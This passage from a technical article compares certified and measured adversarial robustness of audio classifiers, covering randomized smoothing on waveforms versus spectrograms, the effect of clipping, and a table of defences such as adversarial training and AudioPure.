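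Adding the noise to the log-mel spectrogram instead, at σ = 0.02, gave 68.42% certified accuracy on ESC-50 and 91.59% on Speech Commands. The ESC-50 figure is about three points higher than for waveforms, but the guarantee covers changes to spectrogram cells rather than to the waveform. In an earlier example, a waveform attack with ε = 0.001 raised the log-energy of a near-silent cell by 4.6. That change to a single cell is far larger than 0.064, the largest spectrogram radius that 10,000 votes can certify at this σ. A developer worried about maliciously altered audio files therefore needs the waveform certificate, even if its accuracy is lower.

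Processing applied after the noise also affects certified accuracy. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveforms to the range from −1 to 1, certified accuracy at σ = 0.0025 fell to 80.05% on Speech Commands and 53.70% on ESC-50. The theorem still holds if the network and the clipping are treated as one classifier. The drop was probably this large because the waveforms had an unusual scale. The SNRs in the paper imply that the recordings had an RMS amplitude of 1, so clipping would have distorted them heavily even without noise. It would do much less harm to waveforms that already lie between −1 and 1.

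### Measured and proved robustness

The first three rows of this table come from the same digit-recognition experiment, so they can be ranked against one another but not against the smoothing results, which use other budgets or classifiers.

| Defence | What the tests show | Perturbations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, smoothing or downsampling | Measured: at most 1% accuracy | ℓ∞ up to 0.002, ℓ2 up to 0.253 | Very little |
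| Adversarial training | Measured: 71% (ℓ∞), 65% (ℓ2) | The same | About ten times the training time |
| AudioPure | Measured: 84% (both) | The same | About ten times the running time |
| Smoothing with denoising, digits | Proved: 40% | Any waveform change with an ℓ2 norm up to 0.25 | 100,000 noisy copies per clip |
| Smoothing, Speech Commands | Proved: 92% | Any waveform change within a clip's own radius, typically at 66 dB | About 10,000 noisy copies per clip |

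The guarantee is probabilistic because the bound on the vote has a confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong.

Mild filters count as small additive changes, so an ℓ2 certificate covers them too. For a one-second clip, a radius of 0.25 corresponds to roughly 34 dB, which covers filters that change amplitudes by no more than 2%.

The certified 40% and AudioPure's measured 84% apply to almost the same ℓ2 budget. The smoothed classifier could certify only 45% of digits even at radius zero, so its true robust accuracy at 0.25 is probably not far above 40%, and a loose proof would explain little of the gap. Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the noise, which at σ = 0.5 has five times the amplitude of a typical recording. Noise of σ = 0.1 could certify the same radius if the correct label received 99.4% of the votes. Wu and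 colleagues tried only σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and Park and colleagues stopped at 0.02, so neither experiment shows how many clips would reach that threshold.
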